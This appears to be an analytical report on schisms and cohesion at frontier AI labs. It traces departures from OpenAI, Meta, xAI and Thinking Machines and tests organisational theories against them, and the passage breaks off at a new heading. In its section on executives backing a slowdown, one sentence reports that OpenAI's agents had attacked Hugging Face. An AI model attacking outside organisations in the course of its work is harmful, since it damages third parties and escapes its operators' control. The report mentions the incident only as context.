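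The model predicts that spin-offs become more likely as a firm ages, then less likely. A new firm's managers start with similar views, evidence drives them apart, and further evidence eventually brings them together. Studies of cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms found that the spin-off rate tended to rise until a firm was about 14 years old. The model also predicts more departures after a takeover or the arrival of an outside chief executive, when existing managers lose influence, and earlier departures where evidence is clear. AI researchers get new evidence every few months, when another AI model finishes training, so we might expect their labs to split young.

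The theory predicts that successful firms will produce more and better spin-offs, and that spin-offs will do better than other new companies. Data from several industries mostly fit these predictions. But Klepper and Thompson admit that the good performance of spin-offs is "virtually built into the model", because they assume that the person who leaves is the best informed. An overconfident researcher would make the same calculation and leave just as readily, so the theory gives no reason to think that the founders of any particular AI lab were right.

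Some people leave because they don't want the firm to change. Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, note that many founders set out to continue an old idea their employer was abandoning. Several groups have left OpenAI saying they wanted to concentrate on research, which was all OpenAI did in its early years.

Belief, control, money and personal trust can each lead people to found a company, and each motive should leave different evidence. People who leave over a belief should do something different in the new company. People who leave over control should have lost authority, or failed to get it, before they left. People who leave for money should be willing to move again for a better offer. People who leave because they distrust their leaders and trust each other should go as a group and stay together afterward.

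### Anthropic, 2021

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues. It said that it supported the move and that their new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. The group introduced Anthropic the following May, with $124 million from investors.

Amodei has since given several accounts of the decision. In 2023 he told Fortune that a group inside OpenAI had come to believe, while building its early language models, that models would keep improving with more computing power but that this wasn't enough without work on safety. He said the group's members "really trusted each other and wanted to work together". On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because they opposed selling products, and said it was unproductive to argue with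 someone else's vision. In a 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, he stressed that a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere.

These accounts are compatible, but the emphasis moved from what the group believed to whom it was willing to work for. Ilya Sutskever's 2025 deposition covered two conditions that Amodei was said to have set while at OpenAI, that he run all of its research and that the company fire Greg Brockman. The exact demand is uncertain because Sutskever was speaking roughly five years after the split, and much of what he knew about such disputes came from Mira Murati. If the account is broadly right, Amodei tried to get more control before he left.

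Belief alone doesn't explain the split very well. OpenAI's leaders also believed in scaling up models and said safety was essential. The disagreement must have been about how much safety work was enough and who could be relied on to do it. In Klepper and Thompson's model, all the managers want to find the same best strategy, so it doesn't cover a case where they suspect the chief executive wants something else.

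Money explains the founders' departure even less. Anthropic had no product in 2021, and its founders could have stayed at a company that was doing well. They eventually became extremely rich, but they could hardly have counted on that when they left.

Trust is probably the best explanation, and control is a close second. All seven founders were still at Anthropic when it filed its prospectus in October 2026. Their increasingly valuable shares gave them a reason to stay, but the founders of other AI companies left despite having valuable shares too.

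The timing supports Sutton and Chaves, since the group left less than two years after OpenAI created its capped-profit company, its largest reorganization up to then. But Amodei denies that the group left because of the Microsoft investment, which that reorganization made possible. The public record contains no obvious polarizing event of the kind Dyck and Starke describe, though OpenAI's response to Amodei's conditions could have been one. The case doesn't fit the prediction that a firm tends to be in relative decline when people leave to compete with it, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 only six months earlier and was ahead of nearly everyone.

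### Safe Superintelligence, 2024

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after the attempt to remove Sam Altman. In June he announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, who had also worked at OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had led AI work at Apple. Two people are a very small group for a company of OpenAI's size, so SSI is better described as a spin-off than as a schism.

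Sutskever's public statements are hard to reconcile. In his farewell message he said he was confident that OpenAI would build advanced AI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and its other leaders. A month later he and his co-founders promised that their new company's safety work would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", which sounds like a criticism of OpenAI. His praise also doesn't fit his 2023 memo to the directors about Altman. The farewell message is the weakest evidence of his views among the three, because people are usually polite when they leave and OpenAI was still asking departing staff to promise not to disparage it.

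SSI fits the table on influence well. After the November 2023 crisis, Sutskever lost his board seat, and the people he had tried to overrule were back in charge. His views on safety and commerce may not have changed, but he had much less chance of acting on them at OpenAI. His loss of control therefore explains why he left when he did.

Belief better explains the kind of company he founded. SSI's founders said it would have one product, a safe superintelligence, and would avoid distractions until it was built. They resemble the founders Thompson and Chen describe, who continue what their old employer is giving up. One consequence was that SSI still hadn't released a model by January 2026, although it had raised $1 billion in 2024 (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

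Sutskever said on a podcast in November 2025 that Meta had tried to buy SSI and that he had refused. Gross, one of SSI's founders, joined Meta, and Sutskever said that nobody else from the company did. This is some evidence about how much money mattered to SSI's staff, but it doesn't prove that those who stayed were indifferent to it. Investors had valued SSI at $32 billion, and its staff may have expected to make more by waiting.

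### Thinking Machines, 2025 and 2026

Murati resigned from OpenAI in September 2024, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration. Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, and Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, resigned the same day. Altman said the three had decided independently and amicably. Five months later Murati introduced Thinking Machines, with Zoph as its chief technology officer.

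Altman may have been right about the resignations, since two people can leave separately and join forces afterward, and McGrew didn't become a founder. None of the founders publicly said that a dispute with OpenAI made them leave. The company's launch statement emphasized sharing research with other scientists and making AI easier to customize. That approach differed from OpenAI's, but many startups differ from the market leader without having quarreled with it. Belief and a wish to run their own company both seem plausible motives, and the public evidence is too limited to choose between them.

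More is known about who left the company. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. On January 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph, co-founder Luke Metz, and Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. According to reports the next day, two more researchers were leaving, at least one of them for OpenAI.

Thinking Machines and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of why Zoph was dismissed. Murati reportedly told her staff at Thinking Machines that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that she fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Simo also said publicly that the hiring had been in progress for several weeks. Both accounts are consistent with Zoph already planning to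 leave. Neither company gave Kahn and Goldman an explanation on the record, and whichever account is right, the other departures still need explaining.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The same person mentioned frustration over the lack of a clear product direction but said the company had recently dealt with it. This is secondhand evidence from one anonymous source, but it fits the finances. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, but shares in a young company are risky pay. OpenAI could offer more cash and a likely stock market listing within a year or two.

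Computing power and products may have mattered too. OpenAI had far more chips than a startup could easily obtain, and Thinking Machines had released only one product, a tool for adapting existing models. Zoph was to report to Simo, who oversaw products, rather than to OpenAI's head of research. That suggests he wanted to build products, although the former researcher thought Simo might simply have seen a chance to disrupt a competitor's fundraising.

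Money is the best explanation for these losses, followed by access to computing power and products. Klepper and Thompson's model isn't much help, because in it people pay once to found a company and never consider going back. At AI labs, the old employer can keep bidding for the founders, and it gets richer while they are away. Most of the founding team had worked at OpenAI before, but that shared history didn't hold them together. Zoph returned to OpenAI sixteen months after he resigned in 2024, so whatever he had disliked about the company didn't stop him from working there again.

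## Which traits of a lab predict a split or cohesion

Predicting which labs are likely to split is a better test of a theory than explaining a split afterward, because anyone who knows who left can pick a theory that fits. The sociology of factions suggests eight traits that a researcher with enough access could check before anyone leaves.

### Differences that line up

In 1998 the management scholars Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan argued that a group is more likely to divide when several differences separate its members along the same line, which they called a faultline. A team of eight at an AI lab might have four former academics and four people from software companies, four who work on safety and four on products, and four who want slower releases and four who want faster ones. If the same four people are the academics, the safety researchers and the supporters of slower releases, the team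 has a strong faultline. If each of the eight possible combinations occurs once, each member's allies change with the subject.

One common measure is the share of a team's differences that lies between the groups, rather than within them, when we divide the team in two as neatly as possible. The share is 100% when the differences line up and 33% when they are fully mixed. A report on the team's diversity would look the same in both cases.

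A faultline can stay dormant for years. Researchers call it activated once members see themselves as separate groups.

A 2011 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) by Sherry Thatcher and Pankaj Patel was for some time the standard source on the effects. They later retracted it after finding errors that might affect its conclusions, as Retraction Watch reported in *Doing the right thing*, so its effect sizes aren't safe to rely on.

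Zhang and Chen (2023), in *How Surface-Level and Deep-Level Faultlines Influence Team Performance*, pooled 96 studies. Faultlines in visible traits such as age, education and job had a correlation of only 0.13 with the formation of subgroups. For beliefs, values and personality, the correlation was 0.49, but that figure combines just three results, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.15 to 0.83. Visible differences also mattered less in teams that had existed for more than a year. Where members saw subgroups, they trusted each other less and shared less information (a correlation of −0.32).

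A larger meta-analysis covered 24,953 teams, and its results differ from the earlier one's on which differences matter most. *A meta-analytic integration of the faultlines literature* (Thatcher, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that dormant faultlines were more likely to become active when they were demographic. Dormant faultlines predicted conflict, but they harmed performance and satisfaction only if they became active. Both meta-analyses support the general idea, but they mostly measured how teams got along, not whether anyone left.

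A lab could measure its faultlines by combining personnel records with an anonymous survey of beliefs. Outsiders have to look for signs that a faultline has become active. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes how Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI kept many of its code repositories and Slack channels private while the company still encouraged staff to share research. That sounds like an active faultline, but people told this story after Amodei's group had left and become famous, when any secrecy would seem significant. Amodei also had a practical reason for secrecy, because he worried that some research was dangerous to spread.

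### A change in the founders' model of employment

The best evidence about young technology companies comes from *Labor Pains*, in which Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) asked the founders and current chief executives of Silicon Valley firms how employment should work. The answers differed on three questions and clustered into five models.

| Model | What binds employees to the firm | Whom the firm hires | What keeps work on track |
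|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Elite people with long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the right skills | Peers |
| Commitment | A family-like bond | People who fit the culture | Peers |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People qualified for a particular role | Formal rules |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the right skills | The boss |

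Baron and colleagues then counted how many of the three questions the current chief executive answered differently from the founder. At the 101 firms for which they had figures, turnover averaged 13% a year from 1991 to 1995. Firms whose model had changed more lost more people, and the extra departures appeared to be concentrated among the longest-serving employees. High turnover hurt the firms' later performance.

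The effect is considerably larger than the article reports. The article says that changing all three answers raises turnover by 3.92 percentage points, but the researchers analyzed the square root of turnover and got that number by squaring the effect alone. They should have added the effect to the baseline before squaring. Calculated that way, predicted turnover rises from about 7% in a firm that changed none of the answers to about 21% in one that changed all three.

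In this study, it is unknown when each firm changed its model, so some firms may have changed because people were already leaving. The study also measured total departures rather than group departures, and a firm can lose a fifth of its staff in a year without any two people leaving together.

Many AI labs began close to the star model, which Baron and colleagues compared to academic science. Abandoning that model seemed especially disruptive, though only a few firms in the sample did it. So we should expect trouble when a lab that attracted scientists by offering them freedom starts managing them with product deadlines or very large bonuses.

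Meta did something like this in 2025. Yann LeCun had founded its fundamental research lab in 2013, and the lab's scientists largely chose their own topics and published freely. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence group. It used very large pay packages to recruit researchers for the group. In October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some in the lab LeCun had founded. In November LeCun announced that he was leaving to start a company that would build AI to understand the physical world.

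The study would predict that a senior scientist would leave soon after such a change. However, LeCun had argued for years that language models were a dead end, so he might have left even without the change. That August, Wired reported that two of the new recruits had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. Because they were new, attachment to Meta's old ways is unlikely to explain their departure.

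To follow a lab's model over time, a researcher could answer the three questions each year from its job advertisements, promotion criteria, publication rules and contracts. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, describes agreements that reportedly barred some Google DeepMind researchers from joining a competitor for six to twelve months after they left, while they received full pay. A lab that uses such agreements no longer depends only on interesting work to keep people.

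### Hiring from one community or several

A shared background could make a split less or more likely. People who trained together have fewer basic disagreements, and a Bolivian microfinance lender that trained its own recruits had less conflict than its rival. But people who trust each other can also leave together more easily. So hiring from one community should make splits less frequent but larger.

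Thinking Machines suggests that a common background is not enough to hold a lab together. Nolan reports that Mira Murati had hired about 20 people from OpenAI for a team of 60 before she announced the company. By the end of July 2026, it had lost four co-founders within a year, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The latest was Lilian Weng, who said she was exhausted and was reported two days later to be joining OpenAI. Their shared past may have made it easier to leave, since their old employer knew whom it wanted back.

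Anthropic started with a close group from OpenAI and now hires much more widely. 新智元 lists recent arrivals from Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, and says Amodei had warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the company had begun asking job candidates a blunt question about money. In November its stock market listing made hundreds of employees millionaires, and *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) describes Amodei's continuing effort to find people who care about more than pay.

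These questions are meant to keep selecting for belief, but candidates who want the money can guess the right answer. A better check would be to compare what people hired before and after 2025 do when a rival offers them more money.

Employees who join a company through an acquisition did not choose it. Using US Census data, Kim (2020) found that technology workers whose startup was acquired left the buyer at a higher rate than ordinary recruits, partly because of a poor match between worker and firm. Former xAI staff, who joined SpaceX this way, would be a good group to track.

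### Who can remove the chief executive

If a board can dismiss the chief executive, unhappy employees have a reason to stay and lobby the board. Otherwise, they can only persuade the chief executive or leave. This suggests that control of a lab affects the form of conflict more than the amount. We should expect open struggles for power where the chief executive can be removed, as at OpenAI in 2023, and a steady loss of senior people where the chief executive is secure.

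xAI fits the second half of that prediction. Its co-founders began to leave in 2024, and Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that half of the founding members had gone by February 2026, when Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within two days of each other. Both posted friendly farewells, while Elon Musk made it sound as if he had pushed them out. By August another co-founder, Ross Nordeen, had joined Anthropic. No public evidence shows that they acted together. People who can't outvote Musk would gain little by organizing against him, but demanding hours and good offers elsewhere would produce the same pattern.

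*Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) compared the effects of two changes in young Silicon Valley firms, replacing the founding chief executive and changing the model of employment, and concluded that changing the model was more destabilizing. A new leader alone did not significantly raise the rate at which firms failed, according to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007). A board might therefore be able to remove a founder fairly safely if it convinced the staff that their working lives would stay the same. OpenAI's directors had no time to do that and don't seem to have tried.

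### Anthropic's weakened promise

People who joined a company because of a written commitment lose something when the company weakens it, so we should expect more of them to protest or leave.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when its models need stronger safeguards. In February 2026 the company removed the policy's pledge to halt development if it couldn't control the risks. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that if it paused alone, less cautious competitors would dominate and the world would be less safe.

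The theory predicts that departures will rise in the year after the change, mostly among people who joined before it, and that some of them will leave together or give the change as their reason.

So far the public record mostly goes against this. By early December no group had left Anthropic over the revision to found or join a rival, and all seven founders had stayed. Mrinank Sharma resigned in February, before the revision later that month. Jacob Coxon resigned seven months after it, but his complaint was that every company was racing, and he wanted governments to intervene.

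Coxon wasn't a veteran, either. The Straits Times reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only in 2026, because he thought it was more cautious. His case fits an alternative that Baron and colleagues considered, in which a company's reputation outlasts the organizational model that earned it, and newcomers attracted by that reputation soon find they don't belong. If this is common, the people most likely to leave Anthropic over the revision may be those who joined after it.

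The veterans may have stayed because they agreed with the company's argument, which appealed to the same purpose as the original pledge. Some may have thought the pledge was unrealistic all along. Most also had a strong financial reason to wait for the stock market listing. In Baron and colleagues' data, firms that had been public for longer had lower turnover, so the listing may keep people there for a while.

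The next year will be more informative, because employees will become free to sell their shares. If a group hired before February 2026 leaves together and cites the revision, the prediction will look much more plausible. If almost nobody does, even after they can afford to, the promise probably mattered less to staff than outsiders assumed. The company's exit interviews could answer much of this question, if people are honest in them.

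### Forums that can change a decision

Employees have more reason to stay and argue if arguing sometimes works. The food cooperative Natura survived years of feuding partly because neither camp always lost, and Digital Divide Data gave each of its missions formal protection. A lab with a forum that can change decisions should therefore split less often than one where employees can only express their views.

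Many meetings don't meet this standard. Amodei holds two meetings a month for all of Anthropic's staff, at which he talks at length about AI, politics and war, according to Z Finance. These meetings probably help staff understand the company's direction and may make them feel loyal to the company. But they count as a forum in this sense only if a good objection from the floor can change a plan.

Employees can also have power without a meeting. Curi suggests that any deal the labs make with the government or with each other will have to satisfy their top scientists. But only a few people whom the company can't replace have this kind of influence, and a less famous employee who disagrees with them may have nowhere to raise the objection.

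A lab can also abolish a forum or the team that would speak in it. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its seven-person mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to keep the company's work true to its founding purpose. Tech Brew notes that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed and became "chief futurist". OpenAI lost a forum only if the team had ever changed a decision, and whether it had isn't publicly known.

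Someone with access could test whether a forum influences decisions by taking 50 proposals that managers brought to it and counting how many they changed or dropped afterward. If they changed or dropped none, the forum only serves to announce decisions. Ten would suggest real influence, though managers might have dropped some proposals for other reasons.

### Growth and money

Fast growth can leave the original staff outnumbered. Suppose a lab of 100 people doubles in size every year and loses 13% of its remaining original employees each year. After two years it has 400 employees, and only 76 of them, or 19%, were there at the start. The other four in five have only heard about the understanding that the original staff shared.

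The evidence that rapid growth causes splits is thin. Newcomers took over one American peace coalition and changed its aims. Larger Protestant denominations split more often than small ones, but their size doesn't show how fast they grew. Baron and colleagues expected fast-growing firms to lose more people, but after accounting for other differences, they found no clear effect of a firm's size, in its first year or later. The easiest thing to track in a lab is the share of employees who have been there less than a year.

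Outside money should matter more directly, because a group can't found a rival lab without it. Employers respond by paying people to stay. Nolan, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional shares worth $20 million or more, to keep them from joining Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. When investors are willing to fund a rival, a disagreement can therefore cost a lab a lot of money even if nobody leaves.

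Senior researchers from every frontier lab could raise money easily in 2025 and 2026, so funding can't explain why one lab split and another didn't in the same year. It could help explain why more splits happen in some years than in others. A researcher could test this by comparing investment in AI startups each quarter with the number of new companies founded by former lab staff. Even if the two rose together, funding might not be the cause, because a technical breakthrough might both attract investors and give researchers something new to disagree about.

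### What counts as cohesion?

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm. Of the employees hired over the previous two years, 80% had stayed at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. According to Nolan, the report also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse.

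These figures are not a reliable ranking of how much employees believe in their company, because Anthropic's staff also owned shares that were rising very fast and DeepMind's staff faced those restrictions on joining competitors. The figures also leave out anyone hired more than two years earlier, who should be most upset by a change in the founders' model.

No newer figures of the same kind appear to be public. In August 2026 the head of the recruiting firm Christian & Timbers ranked the American technology companies whose staff are hardest to poach. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives the order as Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Palantir and Google DeepMind. xAI came third even though at least half of its founders had left. DeepMind came behind OpenAI, whereas SignalFire had put it well ahead. A recruiter's ranking is weak evidence, but the disagreement shows how much a lab's rank depends on the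 measure used.

You also can't tell a split from ordinary turnover by a lab's retention rate. A lab of 100 people that splits when ten of them leave together to found a rival has a retention rate of 90%, which is higher than the 80% of a same-sized lab that loses 20 people one at a time to better offers.

Checking whether departures cluster would be more useful. Suppose a lab normally loses about one person a month, at random times. Five or more people would leave in the same month in only about 4% of years. Five people leaving in one month for the same new company would therefore be good evidence of coordination. The researcher would first have to rule out bonus dates, since many people wait for a bonus before they resign. She would also need evidence of a disagreement before calling the departures a schism.

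### The six labs compared

The table codes each trait using only evidence dated before the departures, because reporters who already know that a company split tend to see signs of division in its past. This rule excludes the story about Amodei's private Slack channels. It allows a 2019 email to OpenAI's staff in which, according to The Atlantic, Sam Altman called the company's camps "tribes". An empty cell means the public evidence is too thin to judge.

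| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from before | December 2020 | December 2026 | June 2026 | November 2025 | Mid-2024 | January 2026 |
| Differences that line up | Partly | Possibly | | Probably | | |
| Change in founders' model | Yes | | | Yes | | |
| Hiring | | Several sources | Several sources | Several sources | Several sources | Many from OpenAI |
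| Chief executive removable | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Google | No | No | Reportedly not |
| Weakened commitment | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| Forum with power | | | | | | |
| Fast growth | | Yes | | | Yes | Yes |
| Easy money for a spin-off | | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What happened | Schism | No known split | Scattered exits | LeCun's spin-off | Founders left one by one | Several returned to OpenAI together |

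Some of these entries are debatable. Anthropic gets a "possibly" for differences that line up because Samuel Marks, one of its research leaders, said that senior employees were more worried about AI than junior ones. If the newest staff are also the ones who came for the money, length of service, belief and motive may all divide the company along the same line.

OpenAI's 2019 restructuring accounts for two of its entries. It gave employees a share of future profits, which changed what bound them to the company, and it weakened the founding promise to work free of financial obligations. xAI's weakened commitment is its status as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, a change that can't have influenced employees who didn't know about it. Google DeepMind's entry refers to Google's withdrawn pledge not to build AI weapons.

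DeepMind's outcome is also hard to classify. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in June 2026, and 新智元 reports that two more AlphaFold researchers followed. The three may have left as a group, but there is no public sign that they had quarreled with Google.

The row on forums is empty. This trait could do a lot to hold a lab together, but outsiders can't observe it.

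### How easily six cases mislead

Only OpenAI has had a clear schism by the strict definition. A looser definition might also count LeCun's departure from Meta and the joint return from Thinking Machines, in which case three of the six labs have split.

If a trait is present in exactly three of the six labs and has nothing to do with splitting, it will still match the splits perfectly 1 time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three labs from six. With eight independent traits of this kind, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Coincidence is much more likely under the strict definition, which counts only OpenAI as having split. An unrelated trait found in just one lab then has a 1 in 6 chance of matching, and with eight such traits the chance of at least one perfect match is about 77%.

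Between January 2025 and February 2026, Meta lost LeCun, who had founded its research lab, and xAI and Thinking Machines lost several co-founders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't appear to have lost a founding leader in that period. The three labs that did are exactly the three in the table where one person is in firm control. This match is very weak evidence that such control predicts departures, because we chose both the outcome and the dates after looking at the table.

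The traits aren't independent either, as OpenAI's restructuring shows, and people who leave one lab often join another on the list. Researchers could get around some of these problems by studying teams instead of companies. A large lab has dozens of teams with the same chief executive and share price, and in a given year some of them change managers, grow quickly or lose half their members. Team-level studies would reveal nothing about who controls the company, but they would be a much better test of faultlines and forums.

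### Ranking the traits

Since six labs can't settle much, this ranking relies mainly on evidence from other organizations.

| Rank | Trait | Best support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change in founders' model | Turnover in about 100 young technology firms | Doesn't separate group exits from individual ones |
| 2 | Differences that line up | Two large meta-analyses | Mostly measures conflict within teams |
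| 3 | Weakened commitment | Surveys of employees whose employers broke promises | No schism at Anthropic so far |
| 4 | Forum with power | Detailed studies of organizations that held together | Few cases, and no data from labs |
| 5 | Easy money for a spin-off | Studies of social movements and spin-offs | No such effect in religious schisms |
| 6 | Hiring from one community | A comparison of two lenders | Thinking Machines lost its founders anyway |
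| 7 | Secure chief executive | Indirect evidence about replacing founders | Almost no direct research |
| 8 | Fast growth | One peace coalition | No clear effect in the technology firms |

Growth ranks last because a good study looked for a related effect and didn't find one. Control of the chief executive's job ranks second to last because hardly anyone has studied whether it affects splits. It could rank much higher if someone compared a few hundred startups whose founders could be fired with similar ones whose founders couldn't.

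## Where the theories fit AI labs poorly

Sociologists developed these theories by studying orchestras, railways, churches and company laboratories. People there usually knew which side they were on, and quitting mostly ended a person's involvement with the problem. AI labs differ in both respects and in several others, so parts of the theories need changing.

### Wanting to lead for the sake of safety

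Studies of institutional logics usually find that each logic has its own supporters. In the Atlanta Symphony Orchestra, musicians defended the art and administrators defended the budget. By analogy, we would expect an AI lab to have safety researchers on one side and salespeople on the other.

Many people at the labs believe that safety requires commercial success. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a "middle way" in which Anthropic shows that a company can build AI carefully and still do well in the market, so that others compete on safety too. In his November essay, Amodei adds that this works better for the leading company, which can put more pressure on others to improve. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy. An employee who accepts this argument can want more revenue for the same reason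 she wants better safety tests.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* in late November (Zarkesh, 2026). He still thinks that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he thinks that if employees believe their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead starts to look altruistic, and it becomes easier to give up a safety rule that slows it down.

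A hypothetical researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if her own lab leads the field and 20% if a rival does. Her lab has a 60% chance of leading. A long pause would lower the risk from her lab's models to 8%, but it would also lower the lab's chance of leading to 40%.

| Risk if the rival leads | Total risk without the pause | Total risk with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
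| 12% | 10.8% | 10.4% |

She puts the rival's risk at 20% and opposes the pause, without considering money. If she trusted the rival more and put its risk at 12%, she would support the pause.

Zarkesh worries because her opinion of the rival decides the matter. He argues that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI, because a kinder view would make its own speed harder to justify. For example, OpenAI recently published data on how well its models predict text, which he considers a real peace offering. According to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter, he thought Amodei had slighted OpenAI by giving the disclosure a single sentence. But Zarkesh grants that OpenAI may favor this measure because it suits its competitive position, so suspicion isn't unreasonable.

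In his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing toward self-improving AI as desirable. The company could have made each of these changes without anyone arguing for profit.

The letter is one person's account, and Zarkesh's point about bias applies to him too, since someone who has given up a good job has a reason to conclude that he was right to leave. He also credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including the recent training delay, so the belief in leading doesn't always determine what the company does. Mowshowitz objects that a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes, which makes the case for being first weaker than the case for being somewhere near the front.

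The theory of logics still applies here, but it needs an amendment. Safety and commerce still conflict when a lab has to choose between another month of testing and a release. However, the same people may care about both, so the conflict can be largely within individuals. How compatible the two logics seem also depends on what employees believe about other companies, so a lab could become more divided because a competitor behaved well. Zarkesh found his doubts harder to dismiss as he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns.

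### When chief executives agree with the dissenters

In most of the studies, the dissenters are subordinates, and their managers defend the budget or the schedule. The events of September 12, 2026, don't fit this pattern.

Amodei published his September essay at 10 a.m., arguing that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts what followed. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that Amodei was right. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30. In an interview released the same day, he said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. By evening Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, had also endorsed the essay's direction.

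Employees had asked for something similar in July, and Amodei borrowed their phrase and linked to their petition. Some senior people had already joined them by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Staff didn't necessarily persuade their leaders, though. Amodei's stated reasons for wanting a slower pace are that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Both could have alarmed executives and employees independently.

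The executives may also have had commercial motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Amodei's plan committed Anthropic to act alone only in giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. It left limits on speed to agreements among companies and governments. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

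A company that slows down alone may lose customers, but it may lose very little if all its competitors slow down too. Worried researchers and profit-minded executives can therefore both support a joint slowdown, but they are more likely to disagree about slowing down alone. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, effectively dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic partly met that challenge when it delayed training in November.

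The assumption that leaders take the commercial side does not always hold in AI labs. It would be more useful to ask each person whether they would accept a delay if competitors did not also delay. Executives might disagree with one another, and so might staff.

In the congregations Dyck and Starke studied, resistance began after an idea had won official support. If caution becomes official policy at an AI lab, the next dissenters to organize could be employees who want to go faster. There is little public sign of such a group so far.

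### A movement across rival companies

Most of these theories assume that a faction forms and fights within a single organization. But "Pacing the Frontier" has 1,171 signers from competing companies. One of them, John Schulman, co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. He wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. That is, people at each lab could learn that people at the others shared their concern, and that the others knew it too.

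The companies are closely connected in other ways. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* compares the frontier labs to a single ecosystem because they invest in one another, buy one another's services, rely on the same cloud providers and hire from the same small pool of researchers.

In 1977 the sociologists John McCarthy and Mayer Zald defined a social movement as a set of opinions in a population that favor some change in society, and distinguished it from the organizations that work for that change. By this definition, the push for slower AI development is a movement with supporters at several labs, and a faction at one lab may be only a local part of it. This would explain why a defeat at one company need not end the campaign, since its supporters can continue it at their next employer.

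But the boundaries between companies still matter. After leaving Anthropic, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with employees of other labs, safety researchers and journalists, and was surprised by how much they changed his perspective. IT之家 reports that he had described the company's culture as a kind of hive mind while he worked there, and that he urged his former colleagues to meet people from the rest of the industry. They would probably not need this advice if most of them already had close friends at competing labs. Field and colleagues interviewed too few company researchers to show how much outlooks differ between labs.

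Whether to study the company or the wider movement probably depends on what people are demanding. No single lab can slow the whole industry, so the movement is the natural unit for studying demands for a slowdown. A demand for a veto over a launch has to succeed inside one company, where particular managers control the release date. Theories of organizations therefore still apply to many disputes, but researchers also need a theory of movements.

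A researcher could look for a movement by dating every public letter and protest resignation at the six labs. If they came in waves across several companies, they were probably not unrelated quarrels. But a security incident could also set off protests at all the labs at once, so the researcher would need to check whether the protesters had been in touch with each other.

### Cheap exits that help a rival

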